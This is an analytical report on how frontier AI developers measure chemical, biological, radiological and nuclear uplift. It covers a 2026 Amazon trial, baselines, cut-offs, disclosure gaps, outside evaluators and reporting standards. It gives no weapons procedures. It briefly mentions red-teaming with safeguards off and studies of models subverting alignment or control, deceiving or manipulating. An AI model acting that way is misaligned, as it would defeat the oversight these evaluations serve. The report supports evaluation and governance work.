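Amazon has published the most complete attempt to turn a written threshold into a test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) broke Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons into separate criteria and applied them to a model the company had not yet released. Specialists from the consultancy Nemesys Insights were among the co-authors.

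Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and the final sample was 527 usable "red teams", each apparently one person. (The group sizes in the results add up to 531.) Most participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. Nuclear participants needed no background. The researchers excluded people with more expertise, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without a model.

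Participants wrote plans for scenarios that Amazon provided, covering each stage from acquiring resources to carrying out the attack. Three groups worked under different conditions:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A, crossover | Internet through a traditional search engine | Revised their own plans with the model |
| B, control only | Internet through a traditional search engine | Did not take part |
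| C, treatment only | The model | Did not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch, measured by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is how much the model helps people improve an existing plan, measured by comparing group A's first-day and second-day plans.

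The distinction is useful because an attacker may come to a model with a plan already half made. But in the revisionist comparison, Group A had both the model and four more hours on the second day, and no group spent those hours revising without the model, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. A smaller problem affects the generative comparison, where Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model got internet access "instead", leaving it unclear whether those with the model could search too. If they couldn't, the trial compared a model with a search engine and didn't measure what a model adds to search.

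#### How experts graded the plans

The graders were 67 experts, some in the science and others in terrorism, crime or security operations. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and more joined if their scores were far apart. None of them knew whether the plan's author had used the model, and staff removed phrases that would have revealed it.

Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales. Both kinds of expert also estimated the chance that each stage, and the whole plan, would succeed. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so these estimates are untested.

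Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift, the term in Amazon's threshold, as an increase on at least one measure that met two conditions. The increase had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures, and it had to be at least 10% of that measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift. This is clearly better than leaving "material" undefined, because the minimum size prevents a trivial gain from counting as material just because the trial was large.

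The threshold had three further criteria. The first required that experts rate at least 10% of the sampled material as equivalent to expert-level instruction. The second required that at least 70% of plans involve interactive technical instruction, which the researchers identified by keywords. The third, on reliability, required that the estimated chances of success exceed cut-offs based on historical plots. For example, about 55% of 387 known chemical plots had led to the use of an agent, and 3% had caused at least 100 casualties. A model had to meet every criterion to count as over the threshold.

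#### Results by weapon type

The reliability columns show the average estimated chance of success for plans written with the model. The historical cut-off is in brackets. Amazon used the lower of the technical and operational averages.

| Weapon type | People in groups A / B / C | Material uplift over the internet | Rated expert-level | Weapon delivery | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
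| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

For nuclear weapons, "delivery" meant acquiring and smuggling material. For every weapon type, between 96% and 98% of plans met the condition on interactive instruction.

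Only the radiological results crossed the full threshold, mainly because the model helped people write technically better plans from scratch. In the chemical trial, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but not enough, and it gave no technical uplift. In at least one domain, generative and revisionist uplift were both statistically significant but had opposite signs, so a trial that measured only one of them could have been quite misleading.

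In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further and changed its content moderation. It then repeated the test, and the modified model no longer exceeded the threshold.

These verdicts depended heavily on the choice of cut-offs. The radiological plans' 23% chance of delivery was well above the 7% cut-off for radiological weapons, but below the 26% cut-off for biological weapons. The cut-offs for mass casualties rest on very few cases. No biological plot in the database had caused 100 casualties, so the researchers substituted the four that had caused at least 10, which gave a cut-off of 4%. The biological plans' 2.6% would have exceeded a cut-off set at the observed rate of zero, but the plans would still have failed on delivery.

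A comparison with history also doesn't measure uplift. Past plotters faced different obstacles from volunteers writing a plan, and the experts' estimates might have exceeded the historical rate even for plans written without the model. The control group makes it possible to check this, which is presumably why Gupta and colleagues made material uplift the core criterion.

Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. The model therefore couldn't have met the 10% minimum, a gain of 10 points, on that measure, even if plans written without it had no chance at all. It could still have crossed the line on another measure, such as accuracy. An absolute cut-off works well for scores in the middle of the scale, but here no improvement on the measure closest to real harm could have met it, however large the ratio.

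The correction for multiple measures also makes uplift harder to detect. With groups this size, a simple comparison of plans written from scratch has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the correction covered 30 comparisons, the detectable difference would rise to about 0.7 standard deviations. "No material uplift" for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons therefore means that the trial found no uplift that met its rules. Amazon didn't apply the reversed test, which would have shown whether uplift was reliably below 10% of the range.

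### Has this happened to a real model?

There is no clear-cut public case in which a developer declared a model over one threshold and under a similar one solely because the baseline changed, though several results come close.

Amazon's model is the best example. It was over the cut-off for all four types of weapon on the expert criterion, but for only one when compared with the internet baseline. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instruction is now an ordinary capability that doesn't distinguish between domains. A developer that used only the expert criterion would have called for safeguards against all four, while Amazon found material uplift in one. But the two comparisons were parts of a single test, and Amazon never treated the expert criterion as a separate threshold.

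Claude Opus 4 had mixed results against two expert baselines. It beat the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. On a second test, of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic's cut-off was matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions, and Opus 4 beat them on only 17 of the 33. Anthropic considered the first test too easy to be informative and the second unreliable because people had graded it by hand.

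The choice between the internet and an earlier model as the baseline would also have mattered for Opus 4. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 over the internet under the updated marking scheme. If the control groups were comparable, Opus 4 was about 1.65 times as helpful as Sonnet 3.7 (2.53 divided by 1.53). Under a hypothetical doubling rule, which Anthropic did not have at the time, Opus 4 would have exceeded the cut-off when compared with the internet but not when compared with Sonnet 3.7.

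The protocol-writing trial of Claude Mythos Preview compared the model with both the internet and an earlier model. The gain over the internet was significant, but Anthropic described the protocols only as better "on average" than those written with Claude Opus 4.6. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial that allowed more days to work, so the apparent improvement also depends on which previous model is used for comparison. Neither comparison affected Anthropic's own test, which set an absolute limit on failures.

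Claude Mythos 5 is probably the clearest case of wording affecting a verdict. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons because it couldn't replace most world-class specialists. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that the model could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". The threshold's earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" such teams, and it would be difficult to argue that Mythos 5 couldn't. Anthropic called the decision much less clear than for previous models.

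## Why is it hard for outsiders to check that two thresholds match?

Outsiders can argue about Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic published both wordings of the threshold. Comparing two companies' thresholds is harder because each company reports results in its own terms and rarely publishes enough for others to convert them.

Suppose one developer reports that its model triples novices' chance of success over internet search, and another sets its threshold at a gain of 10 percentage points. If p is the success rate without the model and r is the ratio, then

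$$U_{\text{difference}} = (r-1)\,p, \qquad p \le \frac{1}{r}$$

With a ratio of 3, the gain is twice the control group's success rate, which can be anything up to a third. The model could therefore add almost nothing or as much as 67 points. An outsider who knew the control group's success rate could calculate the gain. At a rate of 5%, for example, the gain would be 10 points, exactly the second developer's threshold. But if the second developer measures gains over its own previous model, an outsider would also need to know how novices do with that model on the same tasks, which perhaps nobody has measured.

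A full conversion takes eight kinds of information:

| What an outsider needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The control group's resources, and the date | Search with AI-written answers passes for search without them |
| Participants' skill | Biology graduates and software engineers both count as "novices" |
| Tasks | A model looks weak because its developer chose harder tasks |
| Scoring rules | Readers take an odds ratio for a ratio, or a rubric score for a chance of success |
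| Model version | The developer tested one version and released another |
| Whether safeguards were off | Refusals look like a lack of ability |
| Raw results | Nobody can turn a ratio into a difference or work out its margin of error |
| The cut-off | Nobody can say how close the model came |

Amazon's 2026 trial report comes closest to supplying the whole list. It gives the group sizes, working hours, marking scales and cut-offs, but doesn't make clear whether people with the model could also use a search engine.

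### What three developers disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises the safety documents for nine companies' flagship models as of 3 June 2026. The table below sorts its summaries of three models' biological evaluations by the eight items. The original documents may contain details that the institute didn't record.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
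|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | No human trial | No human trial | No human trial of this model; a "web baseline" for red-teaming scenarios |
| People's skill | Nine biology and two chemistry experts as red-teamers | Comparison groups of 19 and 12 people with doctorates | Experts designed the scenarios; number not recorded |
| Tasks | Described by type | Described by type, mostly with the number of questions | Described by type |
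| Scoring rules | Rubrics for uplift and feasibility | Comparison with expert scores | Overall judgement by experts |
| Model version | Same as released | Same as released | Changed after the final tests; changes described |
| Safeguards | Off in some tests | Reduced in versions for outside testers | Filters off for outside testers |
| Results | Compared with experts and other models | Compared with experts | Described in words |
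| Cut-off | Not recorded | Set in advance for tests relevant to Critical; values not recorded | An "alert threshold"; value not recorded |

The first row is the biggest problem. None of the three models had a human uplift trial, so an outsider has no control groups to compare. The institute found no such trial for any of the nine companies' flagship models. That finding covers only the models the institute chose, and Anthropic ran trials that spring with a different one, Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind could cite a laboratory trial with an internet-only control group, but the participants had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

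The companies still reached verdicts. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for known weapons, and required strong safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High. Meta judged that Muse Spark would be "high risk" without safeguards. Google DeepMind, however, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below both its threshold and the alert threshold that serves as an early warning.

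Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been worse at biology than the others, or Google DeepMind's threshold may be higher. The thresholds may also be much the same, and Google DeepMind's experts may have judged more strictly. An outsider can't tell which of these is true from the items in the table.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use virology questions from SecureBio, but companies' question sets differ. OpenAI's has 350 unpublished questions, while xAI uses only the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. Even if the questions were identical, outsiders could only tell which model scores higher, not whether a score that concerns one company would concern another.

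### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

The first reason is persuasive for the tasks themselves. Publishing a model's results on each step of a dangerous procedure could be nearly as harmful as publishing the tasks, because it would help an attacker choose a model.

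Security precautions can also change the results. Meta ran its sensitive evaluations of Muse Spark on an isolated computing cluster, where the model had no external tools, and treated the scores as a lower bound. Another company that gave the same model search and laboratory software might get a higher score. An outsider who knew only the two scores could mistake a difference in security precautions for a difference in ability.

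But most of the details an outsider needs to compare thresholds aren't dangerous to publish. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from learning that a control group had 12 people, used a search engine with AI answers switched off and worked for 16 hours. Active Site and Amazon published this kind of detail about much larger trials. Anthropic has also published cut-offs, such as its limit of 4.5 critical failures, without any obvious harm.

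The commercial argument for withholding details is strongest for AI that speeds up AI research, where the evidence includes computing budgets and the abilities of unreleased models. Much of the best evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration was withheld from readers for this reason. The argument is much weaker for misuse trials, because a description of the control group reveals little about how a company trains its models. A developer might reasonably delay publishing results for a model it hasn't released, but that reason no longer applies once the model is out.

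Private test sets have a different justification. If questions appear online, a model may learn the answers in training, and participants can look them up, as a few did in the Scale and SecureBio study. Keeping the questions private protects against this, but outsiders then can't run the test or judge whether the questions are good. Publishing a few harmless sample questions only partly solves this problem.

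Some of the missing information may not exist, because a company may never have written down its reference actor. Ziosi and colleagues write that companies document their models unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse them.

Confidential review can overcome some of this secrecy. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, which gave it a much better basis for its opinion. Everyone else still has to rely on METR's account of those passages, and a reviewer of a different company can't use them for comparison.

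### Why outsiders can't just run the trials themselves

An outsider could test the companies' models independently, but a good trial is expensive. Active Site needed a laboratory, and Amazon had to invite more than 7,000 people to get about 530 usable participants.

Checking that two results match takes even more people than checking one, because both have a margin of error. Suppose two developers each run a trial with 100 people per group, and both find that 5% succeed without the model and 12% with it. Both trials show an uplift of 7 points, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two uplifts is about 11 points either way, so one model could easily provide several points more uplift than the other. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 1,300 people in each of the four groups, or more than 5,000 altogether.

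That assumes both developers use the same baseline. If one measures uplift against the tools available in 2021 and the other against today's internet, the outsider would also have to recreate the 2021 baseline, which no longer exists. None of the trials so far has done this.

A baseline that changes as new tools come out is also hard to reconstruct later. Microsoft's 2025 framework compared models with the tools available at the time, including open-weight models. Someone repeating an assessment from that year can probably still download those models, but the search engines and commercial chatbots have changed. Unless the assessor recorded the tools and their versions, nobody can say exactly what the baseline was. If it included a rival's closed model, the outsider would also need to know how well that model's safeguards worked at the time.

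### Verdicts that depend on judgement

Even an outsider with all the data might be unable to predict a company's verdict. Google DeepMind bases its decisions about weapons risks on what the Future of Life Institute describes as a holistic, expert-led process. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. One of the institute's reviewers criticised Meta's framework for leaving thresholds "undisclosed".

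In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps, including pausing development. The frameworks often did not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Two companies could therefore adopt the same threshold word for word and still treat the same model differently.

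There is a reasonable case for discretion. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. Fixed numbers can also turn out to be useless. For example, Anthropic's upper cut-off of 5 in the Opus 4 trial was impossible to reach, so a company that had promised to follow it mechanically would have had to call every model safe on that test.

A company that relies on judgement can still explain which results it considered, how much weight it gave them and what would have changed its mind. Outsiders could then at least see whether two companies disagree about the evidence or about how much uplift is acceptable.

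### How outside reviewers have graded the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every score, they published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so readers can check how they reached it.

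The scores were low, ranging from 8% for the AI company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for the part on risk thresholds was 17%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best company on each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four parts. Companies could improve their thresholds a good deal by copying each other, but they would still be far from what Stelling and colleagues consider adequate.

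Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. A shared risk tolerance would let an outsider check whether two differently worded thresholds limit harm to about the same level. Without one, outsiders can only infer what risk a company accepts from the safeguards it chooses. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, so the level they accept can change without any change in the text.

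Companies often revise their frameworks without a change log that gives reasons, so it is hard to tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. Anthropic, for example, removed its 2023 baseline for known weapons without explaining which baseline, if any, now applies, though it could have done so in one sentence.

Stelling and colleagues scored only whether the documents contained commitments, not the quality of those commitments or whether companies kept them. Several companies have since replaced the scored versions. High scores also wouldn't make two frameworks comparable, because one company could define its threshold precisely against a 2021 baseline and another just as precisely against a baseline from last month.

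The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is broader. Seven independent experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, with no fixed weights. The institute relied mainly on public documents, plus a survey that five companies answered. The highest grade in risk assessment was a C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade for a safety framework. DeepSeek and Mistral failed in both areas.

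The panel found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute also looked for independent experts asked by a company to verify its evaluations and its interpretation of them, and recorded none for any of the nine flagship models. Because the institute can't verify companies' claims, it had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

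Both reviews found that thresholds are too vague, but they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence on frameworks, though the institute's own panel did the grading. Their marking also differs greatly. Anthropic's framework got 34% in one review and a B- in the other. Anthropic had rewritten the framework between the two reviews, but the different marking scales probably explain more of the gap.

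New laws in Illinois and California will require more checking, but not of whether thresholds match, so a developer could comply with both while using a baseline that no other company uses. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will receive unredacted documents and judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

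### What evaluators can see in 2026

Outside evaluators get more access than ordinary researchers, but often not for long enough to measure uplift. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Active Site's trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment. In two to three weeks, evaluators can run benchmarks and try to get harmful help from a model, but they would struggle to run a large human trial.

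Some of this short-term testing concerns misuse. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the biological capabilities of GPT-5.5. For the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of several risks, including whether the model could produce feasible plans for laboratory work. Google DeepMind's evaluators covered weapons risks, and SecureBio and others helped Meta design tests and interpret the results. Without a control group, these tests can show what a model can do but not how much it adds to a particular baseline.

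Evaluators also can't always publish what they find. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over which outside test results appear in their system cards. OpenAI requires evaluators to get approval before publishing results from pre-release testing, though evaluators can freely publish their own tests of a released model. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. This may be sensible for national security, but the public may not be able to compare even two evaluations by the same institute.

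Access can also end too early. The UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). To compare the institute's results with another company's results, outsiders would need to know exactly which version the institute tested.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR roughly the same access to its internal systems that an employee has. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about a company's systems. METR will publish its results, although Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's published reviews of Anthropic have included detailed work on automated AI research, but that work has little bearing on how much more a model helps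 a novice than a search engine does.

OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessments as covering model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Safeguards matter for misuse, but testing them doesn't show whether OpenAI chose a sensible baseline when it decided that a model needed them.

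Two of the assessors have described their planned studies in more detail, and neither study is about misuse uplift. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, covering behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

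Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. But Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce isn't accepting payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The same terms would help a study of baselines, because readers would know which of the eight items were missing and why.

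OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Evaluators inside companies have good reason to start with subjects other than misuse. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. All of these depend on internal systems that outsiders can't observe. Misuse uplift is easier to study from outside, since it mainly takes participants, time and a model with its safeguards off. To check a company's past uplift trials, an evaluator needs the trial records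 more than a position inside the company.

The *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the most relevant outside work so far, questioned the number of experts in Anthropic's tests and the fairness of a comparison between people and the model. So outside reviewers can find serious problems with baselines when a company lets them look. Anthropic also lists SecureBio among its current evaluators, which could lead to more such work.

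An outsider with access to only one company can't establish that its threshold matches another's. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Ideally, the same evaluator would examine both companies' evidence and be free to publish the comparison.

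Several rival AI companies have already accepted the same evaluator. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the report covered the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, and no evaluator has published a similar comparison of the companies' baselines for misuse.

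## What would make uplift results comparable across developers?

Even an evaluator with full access to two companies couldn't compare their uplift results if one had measured how much its model helped undergraduates compared with a search engine, and the other how much its model helped biologists compared with last year's model. Better reporting would reveal such differences, but developers would have to share tests or agree on a baseline to remove them.

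### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and further items for full credit. They think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that fails to satisfy all of them.

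Several criteria concern baselines. A developer that compares a model with people must report how many took part, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they were allowed. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them. A developer that makes no human comparison must explain why and offer another reference point, such as a more capable model's score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models with models can cause "ratcheting", a form of risk creep in which a worrying absolute level of ability goes unnoticed because the comparison models keep getting stronger. This is one reason they prefer human scores, which change more slowly.

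STREAM also partly addresses the security reasons for secrecy. A developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

STREAM's 28 criteria cover only benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on human trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It advises developers to report how they designed the task, whom they recruited, how much AI training participants had and what they did to keep the control group away from AI. It suggests keeping the control group off certain sites but doesn't define a standard control group, so developers could follow all of the advice and still use different baselines.

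The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) gives some of the same advice. It recommends that public reports on human studies identify the models tested and describe participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI model.

### What developers reported in 2025

The best evidence on how well developers report their evaluations is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), written by three of STREAM's creators. It scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

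Individual evaluations did worse than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any one test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while the other two gave human scores without confidence intervals. OpenAI also used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in that format, suggesting no improvement in virology. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

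The three reports predate STREAM, so the scores describe normal practice in early 2025 rather than compliance with STREAM. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot, so the scores probably make the industry look better than it is. They also left out human trials, so the scores don't measure how well developers describe control groups.

### Guidelines for human trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers the trials that STREAM mostly omits. Its 33 guidelines adapt practices from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Researchers who follow them have to justify their choice of control condition and define participants by both subject knowledge and skill with AI. They also have to track whether people stick to their assigned group, and publish enough raw figures for others to combine results across trials.

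The guidelines include a template for stating results, with a slot for the alternative to which the AI is compared. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, it would read roughly: "Among adults with little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the share completing three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to +7), compared with access to the web without AI tools, over eight weeks." A developer whose threshold refers to the tools of 2021 could then see that this trial used a different baseline.

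The guidelines also rank studies by openness. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data and materials, and at the third, an independent party verifies them. Sharing would be difficult for weapons trials, but verification could happen in private. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government safety institutes run a secure registry, where researchers would file their plans before collecting data and independent reviewers would check the methods.

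Nobody has piloted the guidelines yet, and following them would be a lot of work for a company with a few weeks before a release. The guidelines have no lighter version, on the grounds that a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Researchers have to justify their control condition, but two developers could give good justifications for different ones.

### Reporting two baselines at once

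Developers could report every result against both a fixed past baseline and today's alternatives. Let $p_{\text{past}}$ be novices' success rate with the tools of a past year, $p_{\text{today}}$ their rate with the best alternatives now available and $p_{\text{new}}$ their rate with the new model. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{past}} = (p_{\text{today}} - p_{\text{past}}) + (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{today}})$$

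The left side is the total gain since the past year. The first term on the right is the part other tools had already contributed, and the second is the part the new model adds.

Suppose the rates are 2%, 9% and 12%. The total gain is 10 points, of which the new model adds 3. A month later, a second company releases an equally capable model. The first company's model is now one of the alternatives, so the two companies would report:

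| | Gain over the past baseline | Gain over today's alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 10 points | 3 points |
| Second company | 10 points | 0 points |

The first column is the same for both companies, as it should be for equally capable models. The second depends on which company released its model first, so it can't show whether the models are equally dangerous. That column is still useful for estimating how much harm a company would prevent by holding its model back.

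These figures are success rates rather than full estimates of risk, and all three should assume the same defences. Otherwise, a change in policing or vaccines would look like a change in what AI can do.

Reporting both baselines would reveal the "boiling frog" problem, as one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called it, because the figure in the first column would keep growing even if the one in the second stayed small. But a trial would need at least one more group of participants, and the second figure would usually have a wide margin of error because small gains are hard to measure.

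The past baseline is harder still, since nobody has recreated the internet of 2021. It would be more practical to record a baseline now. A developer running an internet-only control group today could save the tasks, marking scheme, permitted tools and results, and compare later models with that record.

### Common tasks and control groups

Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed want shared libraries of tasks, which organisations could develop together to spread the cost. They also suggest standard control conditions for common settings. If every developer gave its control group the same tools for the same number of hours, readers would no longer have to guess what "internet only" meant.

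A library would need several kinds of task. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift measured in written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work. They want separate measures of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Two models could have the same average uplift even though one helps mainly with planning and the other with fixing failed experiments.

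Shared tasks have problems too. Developers might train their models on them, deliberately or not. A task library can't include every route to a weapon, and one practitioner stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Developers would have to share the scoring rules as well as the questions, as the two versions of the virology test show.

Other developers could adopt parts of Amazon's trial. Gupta and colleagues argue that their criteria cover what most developers' frameworks require. They define a non-expert in biology as someone with a relevant course but no degree. This definition would be easy to copy and would exclude the biologists with doctorates who took part in Anthropic's recent trials. The cut-offs would be harder to share over time because Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate them as models improve, so a model that passed in 2026 might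 fail in 2028 with the same results.

Companies could also share a control group by testing their models in one trial. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group had access to models from three companies, so the trial can't show how much each company's models helped. Three separate trials with 100 people per group would need 600 people. A joint trial with one group for each company's models and a single control group would need 400.

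A joint trial would also compare the models directly, because researchers would randomly assign people among them. If the control group happened to do unusually badly, all three models would seem to give more uplift, but their ranking wouldn't change.

The main obstacle to testing several developers' models in one trial is that companies finish models at different times. They would also have to let a neutral organisation test unreleased models with the safeguards off. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety institutes to provide shared infrastructure for uplift studies, which could make such trials easier to arrange.

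Vaccaro and colleagues also propose using past trials to estimate how uplift relates to benchmark scores. Developers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run human trials only for spot checks and worrying predictions. This would require many trials with the same tasks and control conditions. Otherwise, developers could attribute high uplift to a strong model when it came from a weak control group.

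### Linking trials through a reference model

Developers who can't run a joint trial could each include the same reference model in their own trials. Medical researchers similarly compare two drugs through their separate placebo trials when the drugs have never been tested against each other.

Suppose developers A and B each run a trial with one group using the reference model and another using the developer's new model:

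| | Success with the reference model | Success with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's trial | 10% | 20% |
| Developer B's trial | 20% | 30% |

B's model looks better at first, with a success rate of 30% rather than 20%. But B's participants also did twice as well with the reference model, so they were probably more skilled or had easier tasks. Subtracting the reference results removes this advantage:

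$$(20 - 10) - (30 - 20) = 0$$

Each new model adds 10 points to the reference model, so the two appear equally helpful.

This conclusion assumes that A's model would also have added 10 points in B's trial. But if it had doubled the reference model's success rate, as it did in A's trial, 40% of B's participants would have succeeded with it, putting it clearly ahead of B's own model at 30%. The results can't show which assumption is right, so developers would have to choose one in advance and justify it.

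Developers could test the assumption by adding an internet-only group to both trials. If the reference model added 3 percentage points over the internet in one trial and 12 in the other, percentage-point gains wouldn't carry over between them. Developers could then check whether ratios carry over.

The link also fails if something in one trial favours a particular model. For example, B might train its participants to use its own model but not the reference model, or leave the reference model's safeguards on. Random assignment within each trial wouldn't correct for either problem.

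Linking is also imprecise because it combines the errors of two trials. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the comparison is about 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 4,000 people in total.

The reference model has to stay the same throughout. One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a commercial model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. A downloadable model avoids this because researchers can keep a copy. A company could also promise to keep one version of a commercial model available. Any reference model will eventually be too weak to be useful. Researchers could connect older results to newer ones by testing the old model alongside its replacement in one trial, though each replacement would add more error to the comparison.

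Developers already do some of what is needed to make their results comparable. They routinely compare benchmark scores with those of previously evaluated models, and Anthropic's protocol-writing trial of Claude Mythos Preview included a group that used Claude Opus 4.6. If another developer had included Opus 4.6 in a similar trial, outsiders could have tried to link the two trials through their Opus 4.6 results.

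### Could developers agree on a baseline?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes drawbacks in both fixed and moving baselines and leaves the choice between them open. It suggests that harmonised practice might help to resolve the question.

Developers that wanted to use a fixed baseline year would first have to agree on one, such as OpenAI's 2021 or Anthropic's 2023. A company that had used a different year would have to redo or adjust its existing tests.

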